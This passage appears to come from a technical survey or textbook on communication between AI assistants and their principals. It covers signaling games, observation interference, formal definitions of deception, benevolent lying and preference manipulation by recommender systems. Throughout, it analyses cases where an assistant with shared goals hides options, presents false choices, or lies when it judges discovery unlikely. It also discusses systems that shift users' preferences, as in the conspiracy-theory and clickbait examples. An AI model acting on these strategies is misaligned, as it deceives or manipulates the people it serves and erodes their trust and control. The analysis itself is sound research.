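The supplier's adviser with a bias of 0.1 also used two messages, so a vague report does not show whether a speaker has a conflict of interest or just too few words. With more words, an unbiased assistant can be more precise, but the biased adviser still can't convey more than two intervals.

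A speaker and listener with the same loss function can sometimes easily find the best categories for a fixed number of messages. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) cites a result that applies when the logarithm of the probability density is concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions. Under certain assumptions about the loss function, there is only one locally optimal way to divide the range, so a pair that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at a worse division. The result does not cover distributions with two separate peaks.

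Limited attention can also be a reason to say less. Suppose reading about each fact reduces Ana's utility by 2, and three unrelated facts have a value of information of 10, 4 and 1. The assistant should report the first two and omit the third. If Ana knows that it reports every fact worth more than 2, she can infer from its silence that it has nothing else worth reading.

But the assistant can't always judge facts one at a time. Suppose the clinic has two refrigerators and either can hold all the doses. Ana doesn't need to act if one fails, but she must cancel the delivery if both do. An assistant that considers each failure separately could decide that neither is worth reporting, even though the two together would change her decision. An assistant that is unsure what Ana cares about may also leave out facts that matter to her.

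### When more information cannot hurt

Information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because she can ignore it. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, extend this idea to several players who receive the same payoff. They compare information structures, the rules for what each player observes in each state of the world. One structure is better than another if the best payoff the players can reach with it is at least as high in every game where the players share a payoff.

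In the version of the theorem that Garber and colleagues use, one structure is better than another if and only if the players could turn the first into the second by adding coordinated noise. Independent noise alters each player's observation separately, without using the other's. Noise is coordinated if a random draw, unrelated to the state, first selects one of several kinds of independent noise.

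One half of the theorem has a short proof:

1. Take the best policies for the noisier structure.
2. Players with the clearer observations can add the noise themselves, using a shared random draw, and then follow those policies. Their expected payoff is the same as before.
3. This payoff is an average over the possible draws, so for at least one draw it is no lower than the average.
4. The players can fix that draw in advance. The best payoff with the clearer observations is therefore at least as high.

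The restriction to coordinated noise matters because a change that depends on both observations can carry a message. Suppose the assistant sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, and Ana, who sees nothing, must guess. She is right half the time. If their observations are swapped, Ana sees the coin and is always right, even though the swap counts mathematically as adding noise to the pair of observations.

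The theorem also depends on common interests. *Noisy talk* shows that when the speaker is biased, losses are quadratic and θ is uniform, a small chance of communication errors can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. Noise makes a biased speaker's messages less effective, which can give the speaker less reason to distort them. When speaker and listener share a utility function and play optimally, the speaker does not distort its messages, so noise cannot help in this way.

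### A listener who ignores why she was asked

The theorem compares the best payoffs that the players could reach, so extra information can still do harm if one of them uses it badly. Garber and colleagues prove this for a human who draws no conclusion from the fact that the AI has asked her. Suppose the clinic may hold an outdoor session. The weather is dry, drizzly or stormy, and the patients are all adults or all infants. The six combinations are equally likely, cancelling is worth 0, and holding the session has these invented payoffs:

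| Weather | Adults | Infants |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | +4 | +1 |
| Drizzle | +3 | −4 |
| Storm | −8 | −8 |

The assistant knows who is coming. It can hold the session, cancel it, or ask Ana, but it can't tell her which patients to expect. At first, she knows only whether there is a storm. Without a storm, the session is worth 1 on average, so she approves it. If adults are coming, the assistant does best to ask Ana, and if infants are coming, it does best to cancel. The payoffs of the six combinations then total 7.

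Now suppose Ana also learns whether it is dry or drizzling. In drizzle, the session is worth −0.5 on average over both kinds of patient, so she refuses. The assistant does best to ask her in every case, and the total falls to 5. If she realised that the assistant could ask only about adults, she would approve those sessions in drizzle and the total would still be 7. The extra information harms them because she does not infer the kind of patient from the assistant's decision to ask.

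In this model, giving the assistant more information never lowers the payoff, because the assistant always makes the best response to Ana's policy. Giving Ana more information reliably helps only if she also responds well to the assistant's policy.

### Why deception gains nothing

Suppose Ana reasons correctly and knows the assistant's policy. Suppose also that the assistant has at least one message for each thing it might observe, and that sending a message has no direct effect on utility. Then the assistant can't gain by deceiving Ana, because a full report is at least as good as any other message. From the full report, Ana could work out what vaguer or misleading message the assistant would otherwise have sent, and act as she would have acted on it. Since she chooses the best action by their shared utility function, she will do at least that well.

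Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows an assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs. For instance, events to which she gives a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. The assistant can make her less certain by withholding information, but it can't give her systematically false beliefs. This holds even if she doesn't know the policy exactly, as long as her probabilities for the different possible policies are calibrated.

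These results hold even if the assistant's words are not literally true. If the assistant always adds 20 doses to the real figure and Ana knows this, she subtracts 20 and places the right order. Swapping the meanings of two lights in the Lewis game also does not affect the outcome if both players make the swap. The shared utility function gives the assistant a reason to inform Ana, but no reason to prefer a true sentence to a false one that she can decode.

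Even a small risk of misunderstanding breaks this tie. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Ana takes the inflated figure literally, the false report has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, while the true one has none. But if she has learned from years of dealing with suppliers to subtract 10 doses from every figure she hears, she will order the right amount only if the assistant adds 10.

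## When an advisor with the same interests hides or distorts information

An assistant that shares Ana's utility function gains nothing by deceiving her if she reasons correctly, knows its policy and can receive a full report without any drawback. If any of these conditions fails, the assistant may do best to hide facts from her, or even to show her something false.

### Observation interference

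Emmons and colleagues look for this behaviour in assistance games where the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. They call one signal at least as informative as another if someone who sees only the first could produce the second by deleting details or adding random noise. An assistant's action is observation-interfering if some other action, whatever the human does, would have the same effects on the world and on immediate reward but give her a strictly more informative signal.

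An assistant that shares the human's interests often gains nothing by interfering with the information she receives. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software on a remote machine whose error log is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it is not. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With the log on, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore switches the log on, even though this reveals its own failures. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback can instead reward a system for hiding error messages.

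In this example, the human can see everything the assistant knows once the log is on. Emmons and colleagues prove that if everything the assistant observes can be worked out from what the human observes, some optimal policy pair involves no interference. They also identify three reasons the assistant may interfere when this condition doesn't hold.

### Hiding options to pass on knowledge

Suppose the human wants to install one of the ten versions of CUDA, a package for computing on graphics processors. Her computer lists the available versions, but only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. Installing an available, compatible version is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. The assistant can't send her messages, but it can delete versions from the list before she sees it.

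If three versions are available and only one is compatible, the human picks the compatible one from the full list a third of the time. If the assistant deletes the two incompatible versions, she always picks it. Each deletion is observation-interfering, since the full list was freely available. Yet every optimal policy pair in this game requires such deletions, even though the human plays optimally and takes the list at face value.

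This is consistent with the rule that extra information never harms a rational decision-maker, once we consider what the human can infer from the assistant's whole policy. If she doesn't know why a version is missing, she learns little from its absence. But if she knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the shortened list which versions work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition. A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, the assistant could have followed another policy that had the same effects on the world and on reward but gave the human more information, assuming she knows which policy it follows. Deleting the incompatible versions is interference at the action level but not at the policy level.

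The second definition also covers some failures to act. For example, if the assistant knows that a door is locked and could show the human this by trying the handle in front of her, with no other effect, then leaving the door alone counts as interference.

In every assistance game of this kind, some optimal policy pair involves no interference at the policy level. Like the theorem by Lehrer and colleagues, this result relies on the human's ability to blur a clearer signal herself. There might be an endless series of ever more informative policies, so the proof uses whichever optimal policy leaves the human least uncertain on average.

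Letting the assistant communicate also removes the need for deletions. If it can send the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it never interferes with the human's observations. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people can misunderstand them.

### Showing a false choice to learn a preference

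In the second case, the human has the private knowledge. She has to choose one of two computers for a job. Computers are built for either graphics processing or ordinary processing, and the ordinary ones have either Intel or AMD chips. She strongly prefers one kind of computer and weakly prefers one brand of chip. The assistant knows neither preference, but it will later choose a kind of computer for her.

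Suppose both computers on offer are ordinary. A correct choice is worth 1 now and 10 later. The human is equally likely to prefer either chip, and equally likely to prefer a graphics computer or an ordinary one. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite chip, which is worth 1. The assistant doesn't learn which kind of computer she prefers, so its later choice is a guess worth 5 on average, and the total is 6. If it falsely describes one of the two as a graphics computer, her choice reveals which kind she prefers. She gets the right chip only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always correct, so the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

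This is interference at both levels. An honest display can do equally well if the human uses her choice as a code. For example, she could pick the first computer to mean that she prefers graphics computers, even when both are ordinary. That also yields 10.5, but she and the assistant must have agreed on the code, and she has to ignore which of the computers in front of her she prefers. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They prove that if the human always takes the best immediate option when her choice can't change the state of the world, the assistant sometimes has to interfere.

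Messages from the assistant don't help here, because it is the human who has information to share. If each can tell the other everything, there is an optimal pair of policies in which she chooses naturally and the assistant never interferes. If the assistant had only one decision to make, it could just ask her. The paper focuses on assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

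### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The third reason applies even when neither side has private knowledge. For example, a human has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which identifies the better setting and gives its value, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting.

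She chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where *u* is its expected utility given what she has read. A larger β means fewer mistakes, the reverse of its role in the off-switch game. With β = 1, the expected payoffs from the manual and the summary are

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{7e^{7}}{e^{7}+1}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.86 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4e^{4}}{e^{4}+1}\approx 3.93.$$

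After reading the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time in both cases. Compared with the manual, she loses a little by reading the summary when the better setting is worth 7 and gains more when it is worth 1.

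The summary no longer helps when the human makes many mistakes. With β = 0.1, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because someone who chooses almost at random needs to know when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that if β is small enough, withholding information never helps in a single decision. If β is large, withholding helps when the information is only about how much better the best option is.

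For every positive β, some game requires interference at both levels. Messages don't remove this incentive, because neither side has any private information to share. The incentive would disappear if the human made no mistakes, since she would then pick the better setting after reading either document. The result also depends on the formula for her mistakes. That formula doesn't include document length, although Emmons and colleagues motivate it by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. The manual does worse only because she learns from it when little is at stake and then chooses less carefully.

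### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which an assistant helps a human choose one of five products. Each product has two ratings between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees each product's first rating. The assistant sees some of the second ratings and can hide up to four products from her. Its best plan is to hide the products with the lowest expected second ratings.

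Hiding products tells the human something about the second ratings but destroys what she knows about the hidden products' first ratings. The numbers are easy to calculate for a human who always picks the visible product with the highest first rating:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no ratings | Assistant sees all second ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
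| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The simulations, with 30,000 trials for each setting, show the same pattern for humans who make mistakes. An assistant with no private ratings should hide nothing, and the more private ratings it has, the more products it should hide. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, which makes the choice for her, even if it knows less than she does.

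If the assistant could tell her the second ratings, she could pick the product with the highest total, for an average of 1.48, so hiding products is a poor substitute for telling her those ratings.

### Students who ignore half the lesson

Economists have studied well-meaning concealment in models where an adviser decides what a listener can learn. In *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), the adviser cares only about the quality of the listener's decision, while the listener also cares about the effort of processing information. If there is only one issue to learn about, full information is best for any decision the listener might face. With several issues, the adviser may get a better decision by withholding some information so that the listener pays attention to the rest.

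Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work out how to do this for a teacher whose student faces an exam. The right answer to each question is "true" (1), "false" (−1) or "uncertain" (0). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of the distance between his answer and the right one. His effort is a constant κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after learning.

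Suppose there are 18 questions, six of each kind, and κ is about 0.74. If the teacher gives a complete lesson, the student finds it worthwhile to learn only the difference between true and false. He treats half of the uncertain questions as probably true and half as probably false, answers 2/3 or −2/3 to everything, and loses 4 marks. If the teacher presents one true question and one false one as uncertain, the three categories are closer together and take less effort to distinguish. The student now finds it worthwhile to learn all three, and loses only 2 marks, one on each misdescribed question. When attention takes more effort, the teacher should instead exaggerate by presenting uncertain questions as true or false.

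However, this teacher does not share the student's utility function, because she ignores his effort. The distorted lesson raises his effort from the equivalent of 3.0 marks to 6.5, and his total loss from 7.0 to 8.5. A teacher who counted his effort as he does would give him the complete lesson and let him ignore what he liked. The student can ignore material without any effort, but selective reporting can still help Ana if she has to read each fact before she can tell whether it matters.

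Even an advisor who shares the listener's preferences may exaggerate to get the listener's attention. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) notes that this happens if the advisor can't commit to a reporting policy in advance. Both sides can therefore gain from such a commitment.

### Listeners with feelings and temptations

An adviser who shares the listener's utility function can still have an incentive to conceal information if that function depends on what the listener believes. In the model in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015), the adviser maximises the listener's expected utility, including the listener's feelings. The paper distinguishes disliking information for its own sake from disliking it even after accounting for its usefulness. Someone about to give a talk may not want to hear about typos in the slides if it is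 too late to fix them, but may be glad to hear about them if there is still time.

In one example, a client should invest his money but is tempted by a holiday in Hawaii, which he would enjoy if the weather were perfect. The probability of perfect weather is 0.6. Going on holiday is worth 0 to him, and investing is worth 0.5 minus the discomfort of resisting temptation. This discomfort equals the probability of perfect weather minus the probability of bad weather, or zero if bad weather is at least as likely.

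- If the adviser says nothing, the client invests and gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.
- If the adviser always reveals the weather, he invests only when it is bad and gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
- If the adviser recommends the holiday in a third of the cases with perfect weather and otherwise recommends investing, he gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Under the third policy, a client who is advised to invest thinks good and bad weather are equally likely, so he feels no temptation. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that when a listener dislikes information for its own sake, the advisor has an optimal policy of giving only a recommended action, which the listener is willing to follow.

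Telling people only good news doesn't work, because they can infer bad news from silence. In another example, a patient likes good news but prefers not to hear news so bad that he can't respond to it fully. The doctor's best policy sometimes includes false positives. With suitable numbers, if half of all patients are ill, the doctor recommends drastic measures to every ill patient and a quarter of the healthy ones. A patient who hears this recommendation has a 20 per cent chance of being healthy, so he still has some hope.

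Information can also weaken self-control. Suppose a treat gives Ana a pleasure of 4 and causes later harm of either 6 or 12, with equal probability. On reflection, she would refuse it in both cases, but in the moment she counts future harm at half its size. If she doesn't know the harm, the expected harm of 9 feels like 4.5 and she refuses. If she learns that it is 6, it feels like only 3 and she takes the treat, for a net loss of 2. An adviser that shares her considered utility function would therefore not tell her.

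According to *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000), a person with a self-control problem may stop learning even when information is free, and this ignorance is better for all of the person's successive selves than complete learning. But people don't always use ignorance to resist temptation. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals reported in *Strategic self-ignorance* (2016), 58 per cent of subjects ignored free information about calories, which led those most at risk to eat significantly more. An adviser who withholds such information to strengthen someone's self-control may weaken it instead.

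### The same goal but different beliefs

An advisor may share the listener's utility function but start from different probabilities. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an advisor who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Both want the decision to match the facts, and each knows the other expects different facts.

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, Ana expects to need 50 doses and the assistant expects her to need 70. Both would give a survey result the same weight as their initial estimate. If the result is 40, Ana would order 45 after seeing it, but the assistant would consider 55 best. If she would order 50 without hearing the result, the assistant prefers to stay silent, since 50 is closer to 55. It would disclose a result of 80, since this raises her order to 65, closer to the 75 it then considers best.

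Once Ana understands this, she treats silence as a sign that the assistant may be hiding a low figure and orders fewer than 50 doses. Che and Kartik call this a prejudicial effect. It also harms an assistant that really has no survey to report, because Ana trusts its silence less.

However, an adviser who thinks Ana is wrong has more reason to look for evidence, both to persuade her and to avoid her suspicion. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, each of two people with different initial beliefs expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should choose an adviser with at least a slightly different opinion, because a small difference leads to very little withholding but noticeably more research. Letting the adviser decide would weaken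 its motive to look for evidence, because it would no longer need to persuade anyone.

### Is any of this deception?

Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023. It applies to structural causal games, which extend causal influence models to several decision-makers. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition φ if:

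1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false;
3. *S* does not believe φ.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. *T* believes φ if *T* acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. *S* intends an outcome if *S* would have accepted a different policy had that outcome been guaranteed, a test much like Carey's.

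In one example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 if it isn't attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the army always defends, the enemy never attacks. A weak army therefore gets 2 by defending but only 1 by honestly retreating, because the enemy then attacks. When a weak army defends, the enemy acts as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, so the enemy has a false belief and the army has deceived it.

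The enemy may still know the army's policy and correctly put the probability of facing a strong army at 0.9. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy keeps calibrated beliefs. But under the causal-game definition, an agent with calibrated probabilities can still be deceived in a particular case.

The definition gives different answers for the three kinds of interference. Suppose the newest version of CUDA is available but incompatible, and the assistant deletes it from the list. A human who takes the list at face value and always installs the newest version she sees falsely believes that the deleted version is unavailable. The assistant intends her choice and doesn't share her belief, so it deceives her, even though she ends up with software that works. If she instead knows the assistant's policy, then on learning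 that the missing version is available, she would infer only that it is incompatible. Her choice would stay the same, so by this definition she has no false belief and the assistant does not deceive her.

Describing an ordinary computer as a graphics computer is deception even if the human knows the advisor's policy. Suppose she knows that half of these descriptions are false. She still does best to choose by the description, because when it is false, the two computers are equally likely to have her favourite chip. She therefore acts as though the description were true, but would choose by chip if she learned that it was false.

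The short summary isn't deceptive. It gives the human a true belief about which setting is better and no false belief about the size of the difference, since she doesn't act as though the difference were either 1 or 7. The definition is harder to apply here because it identifies beliefs from behavior, and this human chooses partly at random.

These answers do not depend on whether the deceived person benefits, so an assistant can share Ana's utility function exactly and still deceive her. The definition does not settle whether the deception is wrong. Deception also differs from manipulation, which need not involve a false belief.

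### The case against lying for someone's good

According to Levine (2020), people typically conflate honesty with benevolence, although honesty is not always kind, as when telling a colleague that their presentation was poor. An assistant that always chose kindness over honesty would incur two kinds of loss.

One reason for the assistant not to lie is that it could lose Ana's trust. Suppose Ana tends to order late, so the assistant tells her that each supplier's deadline is earlier than it is, which raises utility by 2 a month. If she found out, she would stop relying on the deadlines it gives her, for a total loss of 100. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent a month, the expected loss is 5, which exceeds the gain, and the assistant should tell the truth. But if it estimates the chance at 1 per cent, it will lie. The risk of losing trust therefore deters the assistant only from lies that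 it thinks Ana is likely enough to discover.

The risk of losing the listener's trust may also be too small to discourage lying. In a second game by Sahbane and colleagues, a listener must guess which of three equally likely numbers is correct. The speaker knows the answer but gains by misreporting it one time in ten. The listener is right 90 per cent of the time if she believes every report and a third of the time if she guesses, so she does best to believe the speaker even though she knows the speaker sometimes lies.

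The other loss comes from mistakes that the listener can't correct. Suppose the assistant picks a working version of CUDA 95 per cent of the time. If it deletes the other versions from the list, the human installs a working one equally often. If it shows her the full list with a recommendation, and she notices half of its mistakes and finds the right version, she succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time. The same applies to a doctor who wrongly thinks a patient can't bear bad news, because a patient who doesn't know there is any news can't say he wants to hear it.

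These considerations do not rule out every lie. If Ana would panic at a true report and there is no time to explain, a lie may be better by her own utility function. If she values the truth for its own sake, the assistant will count that too, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it, just as one can outweigh the value she places on deciding for herself.

The economic models support secrecy less than they seem to. In the models of the student, the client and the patient, the listener knows the adviser's policy and draws the right conclusions from it, so the benefits don't depend on keeping the policy secret. Expectant parents can ask a doctor not to tell them the sex of their child, and Ana can ask her assistant not to mention calories. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere with what a user sees and let the user override the interference.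 Ana could even agree that some of the choices her assistant shows her will be invented to learn her tastes. As with the two computers, she may still do best to answer as though each choice were real.

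## Changing what the principal wants

An assistant can invent choices to learn Ana's tastes without changing them. It can also change them, as the pictures of the seaside did, and then the instruction to maximise her utility function could refer to more than one function.

Suppose Ana wants to vaccinate as many people as possible, and her assistant sends her a weekly story about a sick child. After a year she cares mainly about children. The assistant could match the utility function she had at the start, the one she has at each moment, the one she ends up with, or the one she would have had without the stories. Even if it matches one of these exactly, it could still act against the others.

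Some of these choices give the assistant a reason to change what Ana wants. Yudkowsky notes in *User manipulation* that an AI that takes instructions will by default expect more success if its users give it easier instructions. Similarly, an assistant that serves whatever Ana comes to want does better if she comes to want something easy.

### Preferences that the agent can move

Carroll and colleagues describe such problems with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which consists of:

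- a set of world states *s*;
- a set Θ of cognitive states θ, which cover anything in the person that affects how she rates events;
- a set of actions *a*;
- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next *s* and the next θ, given the present *s*, θ and *a*;
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each θ.

Each reward function assigns a reward to every possible step, including steps that happen when the person is in another cognitive state. Ana can rate today an order that would be placed next year, even if she expects to care about other things by then.

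A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$ over the horizon, the number of steps *H* that the agent takes into account. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ stands for the expected total of $R_\theta$ under a policy π, the condition is that no π satisfies

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi') \quad\text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta\in\Theta.$$

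In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a believer. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions rate each step as follows:

| Action | Bob's natural preference | Bob's preference as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

The system should never show the principal the theories if it follows his natural preference, but it should always show them if it follows the preference he has as a believer. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous.

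One might judge each step by Bob's preference at that step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him the theories earns 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a believer, although he strongly opposes this at first.

A defender of this objective could say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument requires the two Bobs to measure reward in the same units, and that it gives each a reason to exaggerate. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 and influencing him earns 800. The natural Bob could prevent the influence by rating the first step at −1,000, which lowers the total to −100. But if the believer then rated each later step at 200, the total would rise to 800 again, and neither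 Bob has a natural point at which to stop exaggerating.

Another suggestion is to treat Bob's preferences as part of the state of the world and give the system one reward function for everything. Carroll and colleagues prove that this always works once someone has decided how to score each possible history, including the changes in Bob. That decision is difficult, and the table cannot be used to make it, because the same numbers fit a trainer who nudges a tired person into exercising. An agent and its principal can therefore share a utility function here only after someone has decided how much each of the principal's possible selves counts.

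### Influence as a means and as a side effect

A preference-influence incentive exists when every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the agent doing nothing. If $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, the condition is that every optimal policy π* satisfies

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_0).$$

Unlike an instrumental control incentive, a preference-influence incentive does not require the agent's influence on the preferences to affect its utility. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded only for behaving randomly, which may change people's preferences but gains nothing from doing so. The definition of a preference-influence incentive resembles that of Carey's impact incentive, with inaction as the baseline.

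An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive without a preference-influence incentive. Suppose the system chooses a two-step plan for Bob and judges each step by his preference at the time. Its best plan is to do nothing, which earns a total of 20, so it has no preference-influence incentive. But if Bob were a believer at the second step, as he would be under the other plan, doing nothing would earn 10 − 100 = −90. The system's utility therefore depends on how it influences Bob's preference, which gives it an instrumental control incentive even though its best plan is to leave that preference unchanged.

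The broader definition has the advantage of covering harm that benefits nobody, but its baseline of "doing nothing" is ambiguous. For a system that recommends articles, doing nothing might mean showing an empty page, a random selection or the most popular items, and each would affect readers differently.

### The reluctant poet

An agent may change what a person wants even if it serves only their initial preference and ignores all later ones. This design may seem safest, since the agent gains nothing from a new preference as such. Carroll and colleagues show the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if this would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it.

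Derek's initial preference favors the assistant encouraging him and continuing to do so. His later preference rates each step of this life at −10. The assistant was aiming only for the poetry, and Derek's aversion is a side effect. The −10 could be any negative number, so there is no limit to how unhappy serving Derek's initial preference can make him later.

The same objective can prevent changes that people have good reason to make. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system keeps showing them to him. If he happens to stop believing them, it converts him again. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

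### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble existing methods.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total reward, with each step judged by the person's preference at that step | Turns Bob into a believer when the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | Total reward by the person's last preference | Turns Bob into a believer even in a single step |
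| Initial reward | Total reward by the person's first preference | Makes Derek an unhappy poet and keeps a believing Bob as he is |
| Natural shifts reward | Total reward, with each step judged by the preferences the person would probably have had without the agent | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural development of preferences unchanged | Rules out good influence, and may leave little but inaction |
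| Myopic reward | The next step's reward by the present preference | Can still influence people harmfully, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | Total reward by one preference chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single total: the agent looks for an efficient policy that every reachable preference rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

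Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, because they count clicks as they happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that methods based on imitating people favour the early preferences shown in their demonstrations. These comparisons are rough. For instance, the raters who train a language model are often not the people whose preferences it will later affect.

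ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, is the most cautious of the eight that still allow influence. Suppose a course would make Ana care more about preventive medicine. Compared with doing nothing, the course scores +2 by her present preference and +9 by her later one, so the assistant may offer it. If it scored −1 by her present preference, the assistant could not offer it, however much she would value it afterwards. If several policies pass this test, the agent must choose one that no other passing policy scores higher than by one preference without scoring lower by another.

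Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only inaction will pass the test, and suggest then asking whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that recommends conspiracy theories, but less so for a teacher or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people. Under the test, a preference that only manipulation could produce can also block an otherwise good policy. *Constructive Alignment* objects that such robustness makes alignment trivial unless designers add a way to evaluate preference changes.

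### Long and short horizons

Influencing Bob yields 110 less reward than doing nothing in the first step and 90 more in every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems with two possible preferences, no randomness and an irreversible preference change. They compare the average reward per step over an endless run, judging each step by the preference the person has at the time. If the agent can get a higher average after changing the person's preference than it ever could without changing it, real-time reward produces a preference-influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

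The theorem holds even if the change is slow. If the change took 50 steps of persuasion, each losing 10, and then gained 1 per step, the gains would exceed the losses after another 500 steps. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive, and can also stop the agent from discovering influence that takes many steps to work.

But a system with a short horizon can also miss the harm that its influence does later. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline attracts a reader now and destroys her trust in later recommendations. Suppose an honest article is worth 5 and clickbait 8 to a trusting reader, and either is worth 1 once she has lost her trust. A system that looks one step ahead always serves a trusting reader clickbait. A system that plans three steps ahead would get 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 by starting with clickbait, and 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 by serving two honest articles first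 and clickbait last. The longer horizon delays the harm, but the system still doesn't account for what happens after its horizon ends. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Asking before changing someone

People often want their preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call a preference about another preference a meta-preference. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. People also care about how a change comes about. They may welcome a taste they acquired through study but resent the same taste if someone else planted it.

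Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender that only avoids changing its users' preferences doesn't serve users who want theirs to change. They propose that the recommender should predict how an item would affect a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's content. The natural Bob would refuse the conspiracy theories, and the person who wants to like mushrooms would accept the recipes.

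Derek, the poet, would probably agree to the encouragement, because he wants to write even if it makes him unhappy. But his consent does not settle whether the outcome is acceptable, because that depends on how far a person may make commitments for a later self who will object.

The proposal also faces a regress, which Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. A recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then obtain real consent to change the user's preferences. Suppose Ana does not want her assistant to shape her taste in holidays. The assistant sends her articles in praise of spontaneity until she no longer minds, then asks whether she would like to see some holiday pictures. Requiring the assistant to ask before sending the articles as well would protect her only if it could not first change her attitude to that request.

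Designers could stop the regress by consulting only the meta-preferences Ana had before she met the assistant. But this applies the initial-reward objective to meta-preferences, and it could hold her to an attitude she has outgrown for good reasons. Ashton and Franklin point out that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. This stability might slow the manipulation, but they leave open how hard manipulating meta-preferences would be.

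If the assistant shared a utility function that included Ana's meta-preferences, it would have some reason to respect them. A large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh that reason, just as it could outweigh the value she places on deciding. The reward functions of Carroll and colleagues cannot represent such preferences directly, because they rate steps in the world and not changes from one θ to another. A record of changing answers is also not enough to determine which changes to respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow changes that result from careful thought and may ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them.

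### Training on approval

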